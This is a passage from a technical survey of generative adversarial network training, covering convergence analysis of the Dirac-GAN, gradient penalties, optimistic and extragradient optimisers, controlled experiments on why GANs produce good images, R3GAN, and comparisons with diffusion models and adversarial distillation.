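The new term, −γψ, pulls the slope towards zero in proportion to its size, as friction slows a swing. With γ = 1 and h = 0.1, 100 simultaneous updates from (1, 0) bring the pair to about 0.008 from the equilibrium, compared with 1.64 without damping. The eigenvalues are now −γ/2 ± √(γ²/4 − 1), or −0.5 ± 0.87i for γ = 1. At γ = 2 the rotation disappears. Above that, more damping slows convergence because one eigenvalue moves back towards zero. At γ = 10 it is about −0.10, and the pair converges slowly because the discriminator is too flat to give the generator much gradient.

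Both penalties are zero at the equilibrium, where the discriminator is flat, so they change how the generator and discriminator train without moving the equilibrium.

Adding random noise to the real and generated samples, as Arjovsky and Bottou proposed, has a similar effect. Mescheder and colleagues showed that the noise damps the Dirac-GAN, giving the eigenvalues a real part of −σ²/4 for the original loss, as long as the noise's standard deviation σ is at most √2. This damping requires f to be curved at zero, so the noise would have no effect with the linear loss f(t) = t.

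The same circling appears in more recent designs. R3GAN's relativistic loss produces it until a gradient penalty is added, according to *The GAN is dead; long live the GAN!* (2025). *Self-Distilling Generative Adversarial Networks* (2026) instead damps the generator, with a penalty that ties it to a running average of its own past parameters. For the Dirac-GAN, the eigenvalues again have negative real parts for any positive penalty. Noise and penalties that favour a flat discriminator are still the two standard routes to local convergence, according to *Image Generation Models* (2026), a technical history of the field.

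### Why the Wasserstein GAN still circles

Training the Dirac-GAN with the Wasserstein distance fails to converge, even though the distance was meant to solve the problem of thin surfaces and does fall smoothly as θ approaches 0. The discriminator's parameter ψ must stay between −1 and 1. The best discriminator has ψ = 1 when θ is positive and ψ = −1 when θ is negative, so ψ has to move from one limit to the other each time θ crosses zero. But the discriminator's gradient is θ itself, which is tiny near the crossing. At θ = 0.01 and h = 0.1, each update moves ψ by 0.001, so the full move takes 2,000 updates, while practitioners usually give the discriminator about five per generator update.

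To prove this, suppose the pair did converge to (0, 0). From some point on, ψ would be strictly between −1 and 1, so the restriction would have no effect. The updates would then be exactly those of the unrestricted example with f(t) = t, which spiral outwards or cycle, contradicting the assumption. The proof holds for any fixed number of discriminator updates at a fixed learning rate, but Mescheder and colleagues acknowledge that keeping the discriminator exactly optimal might restore convergence.

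The gradient penalty that replaced weight clipping in Wasserstein GANs does not make training converge either, because it pushes the discriminator's slope towards 1, whereas R1 pushes it towards 0. Near the equilibrium, the penalty therefore keeps pushing ψ away from zero. With γ = 1 and h = 0.1, each discriminator update moves ψ by about 0.1 however close the pair is to equilibrium, so the steps never shrink and the sequence cannot converge. The damped example above used the Wasserstein loss, f(t) = t, and converged, so the loss alone does not cause the failure.

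### Which methods converge locally

Mescheder and colleagues summarised the known results for nine training methods. "Full space" means that the real and generated distributions both cover the whole space of possible inputs, and "general case" also includes distributions that lie on thin surfaces within that space.

| Method | Full space | General case |
|---|---|---|
| Unmodified GAN | Yes | No |
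| Wasserstein GAN | No | No |
| Wasserstein GAN with gradient penalty | No | No |
| DRAGAN (another penalty with a nonzero target slope) | Yes | No |
| Noise on real and generated samples | Yes | Yes |
| Consensus optimisation (penalises the size of both players' gradients) | Yes | Yes |
| Earlier zero-target gradient penalty, which approximates added noise | Yes | Yes |
| R1 | Yes | Yes |
| R2 | Yes | Yes |

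A "No" means there is a counterexample, and a "Yes" means there is a proof under certain conditions. For R1 and R2, the proof covers GANs built from general neural networks. If training starts close enough to an equilibrium and the learning rate is small enough, both simultaneous and alternating updates converge, and the distance to equilibrium shrinks by at least a constant factor per step. The proof has two demanding conditions: some setting of the generator must reproduce the data exactly, and the discriminator must be able to detect any small departure from that setting.

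Consensus optimisation can create new resting points that are not equilibria of the game, a drawback the table does not show. This happens because it rewards the networks for reaching any point where both gradients vanish.

### What local convergence leaves open

The theorem does not give the size of the neighbourhood in which it holds. Real training starts from random parameters, and no result guarantees that it will reach this neighbourhood. Mescheder and colleagues say they have not shown global convergence. Training also estimates gradients from random batches. Gemp and Mahadevan note that this randomness can push the parameters back out of the neighbourhood, after which they may diverge.

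The theorem's conditions are also hard to reconcile with the results on finite networks. Farnia and Ozdaglar's examples without an equilibrium have generators that cannot match the data, a case the theorem excludes. The theorem also assumes that the discriminator detects every departure from the true distribution, which is a strong assumption because Arora and colleagues showed that a limited discriminator can barely distinguish some generators from that distribution. Mescheder and colleagues left imperfect generators and finite datasets to future work.

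Mescheder and colleagues' experiments partly support the theory. On photographs from all 1,000 categories of ImageNet, a large image collection, an unmodified GAN quickly collapsed, while the same GAN with R1 trained stably. R1 was also enough to train a generator of 1024 by 1024 pixel faces without the usual practice of starting with small networks and growing them. But on CIFAR-10 the Wasserstein GAN with its gradient penalty also trained well, which they called surprising because it does not converge even on the Dirac-GAN. They suggested that it might circle the equilibrium too tightly to harm the images, or that it had found one of the bowl-shaped solutions. A method can therefore fail the local test and still produce good images, which fits Farnia and Ozdaglar's finding that successful GANs had not stopped at an equilibrium.

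### Changing the optimiser instead

Unlike damping, the extragradient method keeps the discriminator's objective and changes how the networks use their gradients. Both networks take a trial step, compute their gradients at the trial point, then go back and apply those gradients from where they started. From (1, 0) in the Dirac-GAN, the trial step leads to (1, 0.1). The generator's gradient is zero at the starting point but 0.1 at the trial point, so the real update goes to (0.99, 0.1). Each network's update now takes account of the other's next step, which turns the outward spiral into an inward one. The distance to equilibrium shrinks by about half a per cent per step, to 0.61 after 100 steps.

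The extra gradient computation makes each update more expensive. Optimistic updates avoid this by using the previous gradient to predict the next one. If g_t is the gradient at step t, the generator's rule is

θ_(t+1) = θ_t − 2h g_t + h g_(t−1)

The discriminator follows the same rule with the signs reversed. The rule gives an ordinary gradient step when the gradient is constant. If the gradient is rotating, the correction extrapolates the rotation, and in the Dirac-GAN the distance shrinks at almost the same rate as with extragradient steps. *Training GANs with Optimism* (2017) proves that the final parameters converge in any bilinear game, one whose value is linear in each player's parameters separately, provided the interaction is not too strong for the step size. Ordinary simultaneous gradient steps diverge in the simplest of these games.

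The emphasis on final parameters matters because game theory often guarantees only that the average over the whole run converges. When alternating updates cycle around the Dirac-GAN's equilibrium, the average of all the θ values approaches 0, but no single generator along the way is better than the first. *On the O(1/T) Convergence of Alternating Gradient Descent-Ascent in Bilinear Games* (2025) gives a rate for alternating updates in bilinear games where the players choose probabilities over a finite list of options. The error falls in proportion to 1/T after T steps if the equilibrium gives every option some probability. Otherwise, the rate holds only near the equilibrium. The rate must apply to averages, because alternating updates keep cycling around an equilibrium that uses every option. Averaging the weights of real networks has no such guarantee, but it often helps. Mescheder and colleagues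 used a moving average for their ImageNet model.

Both optimisers have guarantees beyond the bilinear case. *Tight Last-Iterate Convergence of the Extragradient and the Optimistic Gradient Descent-Ascent Algorithm* (2022) proves that in smooth monotone games, the final parameters approach an equilibrium at a rate of 1/√T after T steps. A game is monotone if two copies of it, started at different points and following their gradients for an instant, never move further apart. The Dirac-GAN with f(t) = t is monotone, but GANs made of neural networks rarely are, according to Franci and Grammatico's *A game-theoretic approach for Generative Adversarial Networks* (2020). The alternative to extragradient proposed in that paper needs less computation but also requires monotonicity.

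Training is difficult even in slightly more complex games. Gemp and Mahadevan analysed a Wasserstein GAN with a linear generator and a quadratic discriminator, and concluded that none of the existing training algorithms converged from every starting point. They designed one that does so with high probability, by moving across the rotation, straight towards the centre. They also warned that their algorithm can destabilise games that are stable without it.

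Researchers have looked for weaker conditions that neural networks might meet. One candidate is the Polyak-Łojasiewicz (PL) condition, which requires the gradient to be large wherever the loss is far above its minimum. This condition is enough for gradient descent on a single loss to converge quickly, but *PL conditions do not guarantee convergence of gradient descent-ascent dynamics* (2026) shows that it is not enough for two opposed players. The survey *Mathematical Programming in Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence* (2026) still describes alternating gradients in neural games as liable to cycle or to stop at points that are not guaranteed to be equilibria.

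In the latest proposal, *Controlled-Minimax*, Luo, Chen and Zhu (2026) use tools from control engineering. They model the parameters of both networks as a moving body and add a feedback force that brakes it. They prove that with a strong enough brake, the speed of the parameters falls exponentially near an equilibrium, and conclude that the equilibrium is stable. But the proof shows only that the motion stops, not that it stops at the equilibrium, because in their equations parameters at rest stay at rest wherever they are. The practical algorithm also adds the correction directly to the parameter updates, and they leave the stability of those discrete steps to future work.

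Their measurements are more encouraging. After seven days of training StyleGAN2-ADA, an established image generator, the best version of their method reached an FID of 2.91 on CIFAR-10, compared with 3.37 for standard training. On high-resolution faces, it reached 5.46, compared with 7.81. They tested nine settings of their method against a single baseline on each dataset, and on both of these datasets one setting did slightly worse than the baseline.

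## What controlled experiments show about why it works

A GAN can produce good images without settling at an equilibrium, even with a training method that fails on a two-parameter example. The theorems therefore don't explain why the images are good. Researchers have offered four main explanations, and experiments that change one part of a GAN at a time help choose among them.

### Four explanations

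The oldest explanation is that training reduces the distance, or divergence, between the generated distribution and the real one. The discriminator estimates this distance, and the generator takes steps that shrink it. The 2014 analysis by Goodfellow and colleagues suggested this explanation. "f-GAN" and "Wasserstein GAN" built on it by choosing a distance first and deriving the loss from it. If the explanation is right, a more accurate estimate of a good distance should give better images.

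*Many Paths to Equilibrium* (Fedus, Rosca, Goodfellow and colleagues, 2017) argued that the divergence describes only where the ideal game ends. Training can reach that end by many routes, and most of them do not lower any particular divergence at every step. If so, GANs should sometimes succeed where gradient descent on the divergence would get stuck.

Huang, Berard and colleagues (2017), in *Parametric Adversarial Divergences are Good Task Losses for Generative Modeling*, kept the idea of a distance but replaced the ideal distance with one that a particular discriminator can measure. A convolutional network, which applies the same small filters across an image, may barely react to a slight distortion but can easily detect blur, much as people do. On this view, the discriminator is a learned loss function whose limits are useful because they suit the task.

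Schäfer, Zheng and Anandkumar (2019) argued in *Implicit competitive regularization in GANs* that training both networks together keeps them near good solutions. They agreed that the discriminator's biases matter. But because a modern network can fit almost anything, they looked for those biases in how the discriminator learns while the generator keeps changing, rather than in what it can represent.

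The last three explanations are largely compatible with one another. All of them conflict with the first.

### Learning where the divergence gives no direction

Fedus and colleagues turned the parallel-lines example behind Wasserstein GAN into an experiment. They drew training points from a Gaussian distribution along a random line in a high-dimensional space. The generator turned one random number into a point on its own line, so it only had to learn the right position, direction and spread. The two lines almost never overlap at the start, so gradient descent on the Jensen-Shannon divergence would have no direction to follow.

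Fedus and colleagues trained each GAN for 200,000 steps, with five discriminator updates per generator update. With the non-saturating loss, the generator's line moved onto the data, even when it started parallel to it. They noted that one success is enough to refute the claim that the task is impossible. Because they knew both Gaussians exactly, they could measure the remaining error directly, and they averaged it over 1,000 runs for each setting.

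Training probably succeeded because the discriminator was a small network with little time to train. Its score could change gradually from one line to the other, whereas an ideal discriminator's score would jump. The non-saturating loss then amplified small differences in that score.

Varying the number of discriminator updates helps to check this. The non-saturating GAN fitted the data worse with 100 discriminator updates per generator update than with 1, 5 or 10. If the divergence explanation were right, 100 updates should have improved the fit, because a better-trained discriminator estimates the divergence more accurately. The result supports Arjovsky and Bottou's warning that a near-perfect discriminator trains the generator poorly, but the discriminator in an ordinary GAN need not become that good.

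The success had limits. When Fedus and colleagues raised the number of dimensions without changing the learning rate, the plain non-saturating GAN could fit less well than versions with a gradient penalty. In a second experiment, they gave the generator more random inputs than it needed. The generator could still find the line, but from a poor starting point it suffered mode collapse until they added a penalty. They used the non-saturating loss throughout, so the experiments don't show whether the minimax loss would have worked.

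Fedus and colleagues then showed that the gradient penalty designed for Wasserstein GANs also works without the Wasserstein distance. They added it to a non-saturating GAN, where the original argument for it does not apply. They tried 27 combinations of learning rates and input sizes for each model on coloured MNIST digits, CelebA faces and CIFAR-10. The penalty made the non-saturating GAN less sensitive to these settings and tended to improve its best results. With the penalty, the non-saturating GAN performed about as well as the Wasserstein version while using one discriminator update per generator update instead of five.

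*Wasserstein GANs Work Because They Fail (to Approximate the Wasserstein Distance)* (2021) provides more direct evidence. It tests whether several Wasserstein GANs approximate the true distance between the distributions, which they supposedly minimise, and concludes that they do not. Some come closer to the distance between the small batches used in training, but approximating that distance more closely leads to worse images. One problem is that it compares images pixel by pixel, which is a poor guide to whether they look alike.

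Huang and colleagues had seen something similar when they trained a generator on a Wasserstein distance computed directly between batches, with no discriminator network. The generator produced decent but blurry digits on MNIST and nothing meaningful on CIFAR-10, where ordinary Wasserstein GANs do well. These results are hard to reconcile with the first explanation, because the images got worse when researchers estimated the distance more faithfully.

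### How much the loss matters

If the divergence were the key ingredient, some losses should also beat others consistently. Lucic, Kurach and colleagues (2017), in *Are GANs Created Equal?*, compared seven losses under equal conditions. They used essentially the same architecture for all of them, except that BEGAN needs a different kind of discriminator. For each loss and dataset, they tried 100 random combinations of training settings, picked the best, and trained with it 50 more times from different random starts. The table gives the mean FID of those 50 runs, excluding outliers. Fashion-MNIST is a set of small pictures of clothing.

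| Loss | MNIST | Fashion-MNIST | CIFAR-10 | CelebA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minimax | 9.8 | 29.6 | 72.7 | 65.6 |
| Non-saturating | 6.8 | 26.5 | 58.5 | 55.0 |
| Least squares | 7.8 | 30.7 | 87.1 | 53.9 |
| Wasserstein, clipped weights | 6.7 | 21.5 | 55.2 | 41.3 |
| Wasserstein, gradient penalty | 20.3 | 24.5 | 55.8 | 30.0 |
| DRAGAN | 7.6 | 27.7 | 69.8 | 42.3 |
| BEGAN | 13.1 | 22.9 | 71.4 | 38.9 |

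No loss is best on every dataset. The Wasserstein GAN with gradient penalty is best on CelebA by a wide margin and worst on MNIST. Lucic and colleagues concluded that they had no evidence of any loss consistently beating the non-saturating loss from 2014. That claim is slightly stronger than the table supports, since the Wasserstein GAN with clipped weights has a lower mean on all four datasets, by only 0.1 on MNIST but by almost 14 on CelebA. However, the Wasserstein GAN was harder to tune because it was more sensitive to the choice of settings, whereas settings that suited the non-saturating GAN on one dataset carried over to others.

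More strikingly, a loss that looked worse could overtake a better one if it had a larger tuning budget, meaning more attempts at finding good settings. With a small budget, Lucic and colleagues could not establish any significant difference between the losses. Researchers often published only their best score, so a new method could look like an advance because its inventors had tried more settings. Lucic and colleagues suggested that much of the reported improvement might come from computation and tuning rather than new algorithms, but acknowledged that larger networks and harder datasets might reveal bigger differences.

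This sensitivity was still a concern in 2023, when *Mind the (optimality) Gap* evaluated a new learning-rate schedule by training more than 25,000 GANs under different tuning budgets, with five random starts for every setting. The paper justifies the size of the study on the grounds that many GAN papers report only one random start and do not state how much tuning they did.

### Where training stops

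According to the second explanation, training can take many routes, and those routes lead to a Nash equilibrium. In *A Closer Look at the Optimization Landscapes of Generative Adversarial Networks*, Berard, Gidel and colleagues (2019) examined networks at the end of training to test whether they had reached such an equilibrium. They trained GANs on a mixture of two Gaussians, on MNIST and on CIFAR-10, using both the non-saturating loss and the Wasserstein loss with gradient penalty, and took the best-performing parameters from each run.

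At a local Nash equilibrium, neither network's own loss can curve downwards in any direction. Berard and colleagues measured this curvature and found that the generators scored well even though in every case they were at a saddle point, where the loss rises in some directions and falls in others. With the non-saturating loss on CIFAR-10, the discriminator was also at a saddle point.

GAN training can stop at a point where one network could still improve. Berard and colleagues explained this with a three-parameter game. When the generator moves in a direction that would lower its loss, the discriminator's response makes that direction raise the loss instead. The researchers compared this to a ball on a saddle, which rolls off if the saddle is still but stays at the centre if the saddle rotates fast enough. The test for a Nash equilibrium holds the opponent fixed, so it misses this kind of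 stability.

Most of the end points appeared to be stable when both networks moved together, and the one clear exception performed about as well as the rest. But the evidence for stability is weaker than the evidence against equilibrium, because Berard and colleagues computed only the largest eigenvalues. A single negative eigenvalue shows that a loss is not at a minimum, while stability depends on the signs of all of them.

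In the same measurements, the eigenvalues had large imaginary parts on every dataset, so the rotation seen in the toy Dirac-GAN also occurs in GANs that generate images. Together with Farnia and Ozdaglar's frozen-discriminator test, these results support the claim that GANs can learn by many routes, but not that those routes end at a Nash equilibrium.

### The discriminator as a learned loss

Huang and colleagues supported the third explanation with an analogy to supervised learning. Suppose a program has to fill in 20 yes-or-no labels. A strict loss treats any mistake as complete failure, while a lenient loss counts the wrong labels. They cited a theorem by Osokin and colleagues on how many training examples such problems need. Under the strict loss, that number grows in the worst case with the number of possible answers, which is about a million here, while under the lenient loss it can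 grow with the number of labels, which is 20. The lenient loss is easier to learn from because it gives credit for partly correct answers.

An ideal divergence resembles the strict loss because it can stay at its maximum however close the generator gets to the real data, while a limited discriminator resembles the lenient loss. Huang and colleagues did not prove that the theorem applies to GANs, and said that extending it would be difficult.

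They did show that what the same formula measures depends on the discriminator. They compared MNIST with altered copies of itself, using a linear discriminator and two more complex networks. When they added random noise to the images, the linear discriminator could not detect it because the noise left the average image unchanged, but a convolutional network could. When they rotated the digits, the Jensen-Shannon version of the loss quickly reached its maximum with every discriminator except the linear one, while the Wasserstein version kept rising with the angle.

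Two further experiments compared a GAN with a variational autoencoder (VAE), a generative model that learns without an opponent, by compressing and reconstructing training images. The GAN used the Wasserstein loss with a gradient penalty. For the first experiment, Huang and colleagues collected 1,585 handwritten eights at 512 by 512 pixels. The pen strokes are so thin that two eights barely overlap, which makes pixel-by-pixel comparison nearly useless. The GAN and the VAE had almost the same architectures, but the GAN produced sharp digits at every resolution they tried, while the VAE's digits were blurry at high resolution and some looked like the average of two eights.

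In the second experiment, each training image showed five digits that add up to 25. There are 5,631 such combinations, and Huang and colleagues kept a fifth of them out of training. They then used a digit classifier to add up the digits in generated images:

- The GAN's sums clustered around 25, though many were still wrong. The VAE's sums were more spread out and not centred on 25.
- The GAN also produced more of the valid combinations, including the ones missing from its training data. The VAE did worse on this measure than a simple baseline that drew each digit independently.

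Huang and colleagues suggested that a discriminator could discover the addition rule without being given it, because recognising and adding digits is an easy task for a classifier. This is plausible, but the comparison can't show that the discriminator's biases were why adversarial training beat the VAE, because a GAN and a VAE differ in many other ways. Testing that explanation requires changing the discriminator and keeping everything else the same.

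Arora and Zhang (2017), in *Do GANs actually learn the distribution?*, did this while measuring the variety of generated images. Their test uses the birthday paradox, the fact that a group of only 23 people is more likely than not to include two with the same birthday. If a generator can produce N equally likely images, a batch of s images contains a repeat with a probability of about 1 − e^(−s²/2N). Repeats therefore become likely once s is around the square root of N. The test runs as follows:

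1. Generate a batch of images.
2. Have a program select the 20 most similar pairs.
3. Inspect those pairs by eye for near-duplicates.
4. Repeat with new batches to find the size at which half of them contain a duplicate.

For a standard GAN of the time, trained on CelebA, a batch of about 400 faces had an even chance of containing a duplicate. Arora and Zhang concluded that the generator had fewer than about 400² (160,000) distinct faces. The birthday-problem formula gives a somewhat lower figure, about 115,000 if all faces are equally likely. Batches of 640 contained duplicates 90 per cent of the time, which implies about 89,000. Training a mixture of three GANs did not help. ALI, which also trains a network to map images back to the generator's random input, reached an even chance of a duplicate at 1,000 faces, which implies about a million distinct images when squared.

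The generators had not simply memorised their data, since the training images closest to the duplicates were visibly different. The test can also find duplicates when a generator produces a few images far too often and the rest rarely, which is also a form of mode collapse. On CIFAR-10, a more advanced GAN repeated a ship within 500 images and a car within only 50.

Arora and Zhang then trained GANs with discriminators of eight different sizes and kept the other settings fixed. The variety of the generator's output grew almost in proportion to the size of the discriminator and then levelled off, as the theorem on limited discriminators would suggest. This supports the idea that the discriminator's abilities shape what the generator learns. It also shows a limitation that Huang and colleagues gave less attention to, which is that a difference the discriminator can't detect has no effect on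 the generator, even if it matters to people.

Arora and Zhang called the experiment crude and wanted more extensive tests. Their results describe early GANs, and the estimates of 160,000 or a million faces don't apply to later generators.

### Whether competition itself regularises

Schäfer and colleagues began with what they called the GAN dilemma. An unrestricted discriminator can become perfect, and its output then contains no information about image quality. A gradient penalty prevents this but requires a measure of image similarity, usually pixel-by-pixel distance. Neither an unrestricted discriminator nor a penalized one explains why the generated images look good to people, so the team looked for the explanation in the training process.

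Their simplest example has one number for each player. The first player chooses x to minimise x² + 10xy + y², and the second chooses y to maximise it. The point (0, 0) is the worst possible place for the second player, whose payoff when x is 0 is y². If x stays at 0, gradient steps carry y away from zero at a growing speed. But suppose both players update together, with a step size of 0.09 for x and 0.01 for y:

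x ← 0.82x − 0.9y and y ← 0.1x + 1.02y

These updates spiral into (0, 0), getting about 4 per cent closer per step on average. Whenever y moves away from 0, x moves in the opposite direction, and the 10xy term then pushes y back. Convergence depends on the second player being slow. If both step sizes are 0.03, the same updates spiral outwards.

Schäfer and colleagues think something similar selects good generators. If a generator has an obvious flaw, the discriminator quickly learns to exploit it, and the two networks move away from their current state. If the remaining flaws are subtle, the discriminator learns slowly and the networks stay near that state. This produces realistic images only if the flaws that a discriminator learns fastest are also the ones that people notice most, which Schäfer and colleagues stated as a hypothesis.

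An experiment on CIFAR-10 tested this hypothesis by stopping GAN training early at various points to get generators of different quality, then training a new discriminator against each one. Every discriminator eventually became almost perfect, but took longer against the generators with better Inception Scores. That fits the hypothesis, although better images would be harder to detect under any of the four explanations.

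In another experiment, they trained a GAN on MNIST until it produced good digits. When they kept training both networks, the losses stayed fairly stable, at least for a while. When they froze the generator and trained only the discriminator, its loss fell rapidly towards zero and its parameters moved away much faster. This overtrained discriminator was fragile, and its loss rose sharply when they let the generator train against it for a few steps. The experiment shows that joint training restrains the discriminator, but any classifier improves faster against a fixed target, so it doesn't show that this restraint is why the images are good.

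Schäfer and colleagues' strongest evidence comes from an experiment that increased the effect. They took an existing Wasserstein GAN, removed its gradient penalty, and trained it on CIFAR-10 with competitive gradient descent, in which each network's update accounts for how the other network's simultaneous update will change its own loss. The GAN reached a higher Inception Score than every other combination they tried, including those with explicit penalties, and it also had an advantage in FID. This training needed considerably more computation than the best conventional methods, and the original loss without any explicit restriction still behaved erratically.

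A GAN can train without an explicit penalty if each network's update accounts for the other's expected update. But competitive gradient descent, which updates the networks this way, also reduces the rotation that disrupts ordinary training, much as the extragradient method does. Better convergence could therefore explain its higher scores, even if the method doesn't specifically favor realistic images.

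### What R3GAN owes to its loss and its architecture

*The GAN is dead; long live the GAN!* develops R3GAN by first changing the loss and then rebuilding the networks in stages. The results provide some of the clearest evidence on how much the loss and the networks each contribute.

The loss is relativistic, which means that the discriminator scores each generated image relative to a real one. As in the Dirac-GAN, a high score marks an image as generated. With f(t) = −log(1 + e^(−t)), the two objectives are

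Classic: the average of f(D(G(z))) + f(−D(x))

Relativistic: the average of f(D(G(z)) − D(x))

The relativistic objective depends only on the difference between the discriminator's scores for the real and generated images in each pair, so adding 10 to every score changes the classic objective but not the relativistic one. Under the classic objective, the discriminator may be able to separate all real images from all generated ones with a single boundary. The generator then only has to move its images just past that boundary, and they can all end up in the same place. The relativistic objective compares each generated image with particular real ones, which keeps a boundary near every real image, so the generator is still penalized for leaving some of them out.

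*Towards a Better Global Loss Landscape of GANs* (Sun, Fang and Schwing, 2020) had formalized this argument. It proved that a class of losses, including the original GAN loss, has exponentially many bad basins, regions where training can get trapped in a collapsed state, whereas the relativistic loss has none. The result guarantees that a path to the best solution exists, but gradient descent may not follow it.

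Training with the relativistic loss still circles without a gradient penalty, so R3GAN uses two, R1 on real images and R2 on generated ones. Its developers tested these parts on StackedMNIST, where each image combines three digits, giving 1,000 possible combinations. A classifier identified the combinations that each generator produced. The last column shows how far their frequencies were from equal, measured by the Kullback-Leibler divergence, where zero means exactly equal.

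| Loss | Penalties | Combinations produced | Divergence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relativistic | R1 and R2 | 1,000 | 0.078 |
| Classic | R1 and R2 | 693 | 0.927 |
| Relativistic | R1 only | Training diverged | – |
| Classic | R1 only | Training diverged | – |

The second penalty determined whether training worked, and the relativistic loss determined how much of the data the generator covered. Both losses have the same ideal solution, so the difference in coverage between 693 and 1,000 modes must come from how training proceeds, which supports Fedus and colleagues' argument. The failures with R1 alone count against the idea that competition regularises training enough by itself, at least with ordinary gradient updates.

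Those failures also show that R1's local guarantee can be of little use in practice. Early in training, R1 has little influence on the discriminator around generated images, and the discriminator's slopes there grew out of control. Changing the strength of R1 by a factor of 1,000 did not stop the relativistic version from failing.

For realistic images, the developers started from StyleGAN2, an established generator, and trained each version on 256-by-256-pixel photographs of faces from the FFHQ collection. The runs were short, ending when the discriminator had seen 5 million real images.

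| Cumulative step | FID | Change |
|---|---|---|
| StyleGAN2 | 7.52 | |
| Remove its special features | 12.46 | +4.94 |
| Use the relativistic loss with R1 and R2 | 11.65 | −0.81 |
| Rebuild both networks from modern residual blocks | 9.95 | −1.70 |
| Widen the blocks using grouped convolutions | 7.51 | −2.44 |
| Make the middle of each block its widest part | 7.05 | −0.46 |

(A residual block adds its output to its input, which makes deep networks easier to train. Grouped convolutions process the image's features in separate groups, which saves parameters and allows wider layers.)

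FID fell by 5.41 from the stripped-down version to the final one. The change in loss function accounts for 0.81 of that, or 15 per cent, and the changes in architecture account for the rest. Some of the architectural gain may be due to size, because the generator grew by about a quarter when the developers introduced residual blocks.

The developers argue that the loss contributed more than its own step suggests, because stable training allowed them to rebuild the networks. That may be true, but the sequence doesn't include the run that would test it, which is the new architecture with the old loss. The architecture also improved variety. On StackedMNIST, the final networks with the same loss covered all 1,000 combinations and reduced the divergence from 0.078 to 0.029.

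After full training, R3GAN reached an FID of 2.75 on the same face dataset, compared with 3.78 for StyleGAN2. This gap of 1.03 is more than twice the 0.47 gap in the short runs. The developers had also tuned the training settings and schedule for the final model, and Lucic and colleagues showed that tuning alone can produce differences between GANs that look like advances in design.

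## What finished image generators can do and what they miss

The GANs of 2014 produced very small pictures, such as MNIST digits and CIFAR-10 photographs of 32 by 32 pixels. By the end of 2018, StyleGAN could produce portraits of nonexistent people at 1024 by 1024 pixels, and BigGAN could produce photographs in any of ImageNet's 1,000 categories. Hulzebosch, Ibrahimi and Worring noted in *Detecting CNN-Generated Facial Images in Real-World Scenarios* (2020) that people had trouble telling such images from real ones. GANs held the best scores on most image tasks until 2021, when a method with no adversary overtook them.

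### Diffusion models and the need for an adversary

Dhariwal and Nichol (2021), in *Diffusion Models Beat GANs on Image Synthesis*, used a diffusion model, a network that learns to remove noise from images. Each training step goes as follows:

1. Take a real image and add random noise at a randomly chosen strength.
2. Give the network the noisy image and the noise strength, and have it predict the noise.
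3. Adjust the network to reduce the squared difference between its prediction and the noise actually added.

To produce an image, the program starts from pure noise and repeatedly removes a little of the noise that the network predicts. Dhariwal and Nichol used 250 such steps for ImageNet and 1,000 for LSUN, a large collection of photographs sorted by scene and object. Training on squared error often leads to blurry images, because the average of the possible images gives the lowest expected error. A diffusion model's early predictions are blurry for the same reason, but the program moves only a short way towards each one before the network makes another. The training target never changes, and no second network is trained against the first.

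The table compares the diffusion model with the GANs that held the record or came close. Recall is the share of real images that fall within the range of the generated ones, so higher recall means more variety. The last column gives recall for whichever version of the diffusion model had the better FID.

| Dataset (width in pixels) | GAN | FID, GAN | FID, diffusion | FID, guided diffusion | Recall, GAN | Recall, diffusion |
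|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LSUN bedrooms (256) | StyleGAN | 2.35 | 1.90 | – | 0.48 | 0.51 |
| LSUN horses (256) | StyleGAN2 | 3.84 | 2.57 | – | 0.48 | 0.55 |
| LSUN cats (256) | StyleGAN2 | 7.25 | 5.57 | – | 0.43 | 0.52 |
| ImageNet (64) | BigGAN-deep | 4.06 | 2.07 | – | 0.48 | 0.63 |
| ImageNet (256) | BigGAN-deep | 6.95 | 10.94 | 4.59 | 0.28 | 0.52 |
| ImageNet (512) | BigGAN-deep | 8.43 | 23.24 | 7.72 | 0.29 | 0.42 |

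On the two larger ImageNet sizes, the diffusion model won only with classifier guidance, for which Dhariwal and Nichol trained a separate classifier to identify the category of noisy photographs. At each sampling step, the program computes how a change in each pixel would affect the classifier's log-probability for the desired category, multiplies these slopes by a chosen scale, and shifts the image by the result. A discriminator gives a generator the same kind of slopes. But this classifier learned from labelled real images and then stayed fixed, and the diffusion network never trained against it.

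Raising the scale from 1 to 10 on the 256-pixel images, which made the generator rely more heavily on the classifier, increased precision from 0.82 to 0.88. Precision is the share of generated images that fall within the range of real ones. But recall fell from 0.52 to 0.32, and the FID worsened from 4.59 to 9.11.

Generating realistic or varied images therefore doesn't require opposed objectives, and on LSUN and the small ImageNet images it didn't require a second network either. This comparison can't show how much the discriminator contributes to a GAN, because the models also differed in architecture and in the number of passes per image. Dhariwal and Nichol suspected that GANs had been ahead partly because researchers had spent years refining GAN networks, and they redesigned the diffusion network before making the comparison. Model size can also affect the results. *Revisiting the Evaluation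 of Image Synthesis with GANs* (2023) found that a later diffusion model with 675 million parameters performed about as well as StyleGAN-XL, a GAN with 166 million.

The gain in variety is real but hard to measure. In a side-by-side comparison, the diffusion model's images included single flamingos, close-ups of ostrich heads, and a tench (a freshwater fish) without a person holding it, all of which were missing from BigGAN's. However, recall, a measure of variety, measures only whether a kind of image appears at all. *How Faithful is your Synthetic Data?* (2021) showed this by gradually replacing the digits 1 to 9 with zeros in a set of generated digits. Standard recall did not fall until the other digits had disappeared completely.

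### Adversarial losses for faster diffusion models

The main drawback of diffusion models is that they are slow, since a GAN needs one pass through its network to generate an image and a diffusion model may need hundreds. The usual remedy is distillation, which trains a student model to reproduce in a few steps what the original model, the teacher, produces in many. A student trained only to match the teacher's images tends to lose fine detail. Adding a discriminator helps restore that detail, and by 2025 this had become an established use of adversarial losses.

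Oganov, Bykov and colleagues (2025), in *GAS*, trained the same student with and without a discriminator. The student uses the teacher's diffusion network unchanged. Training adjusts only the sampling procedure, meaning the noise levels at which the program runs the network and the weights with which it combines the results. For a student that makes four passes, that is a few dozen numbers at most. One round of training has four steps:

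1. Draw random noise and produce an image from it with the teacher's full sampler.
2. Produce the student's image from the same noise in only a few passes, and measure how far it is from the teacher's.
3. Show the discriminator the student's image together with a teacher's image made from different noise, and train it to tell them apart. The loss and the two gradient penalties come from R3GAN.
4. Adjust the student to reduce both its distance from the teacher's image and its adversarial loss.

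The version without a discriminator omits step 3 and the adversarial part of step 4. The table gives the FID of each version. The larger number of passes is 10 for the first three datasets and 7 for the other two.

| Dataset | 4 passes, without | 4 passes, with | 10 or 7 passes, without | 10 or 7 passes, with | Teacher |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 4.41 | 4.05 | 2.18 | 2.17 | 2.03 |
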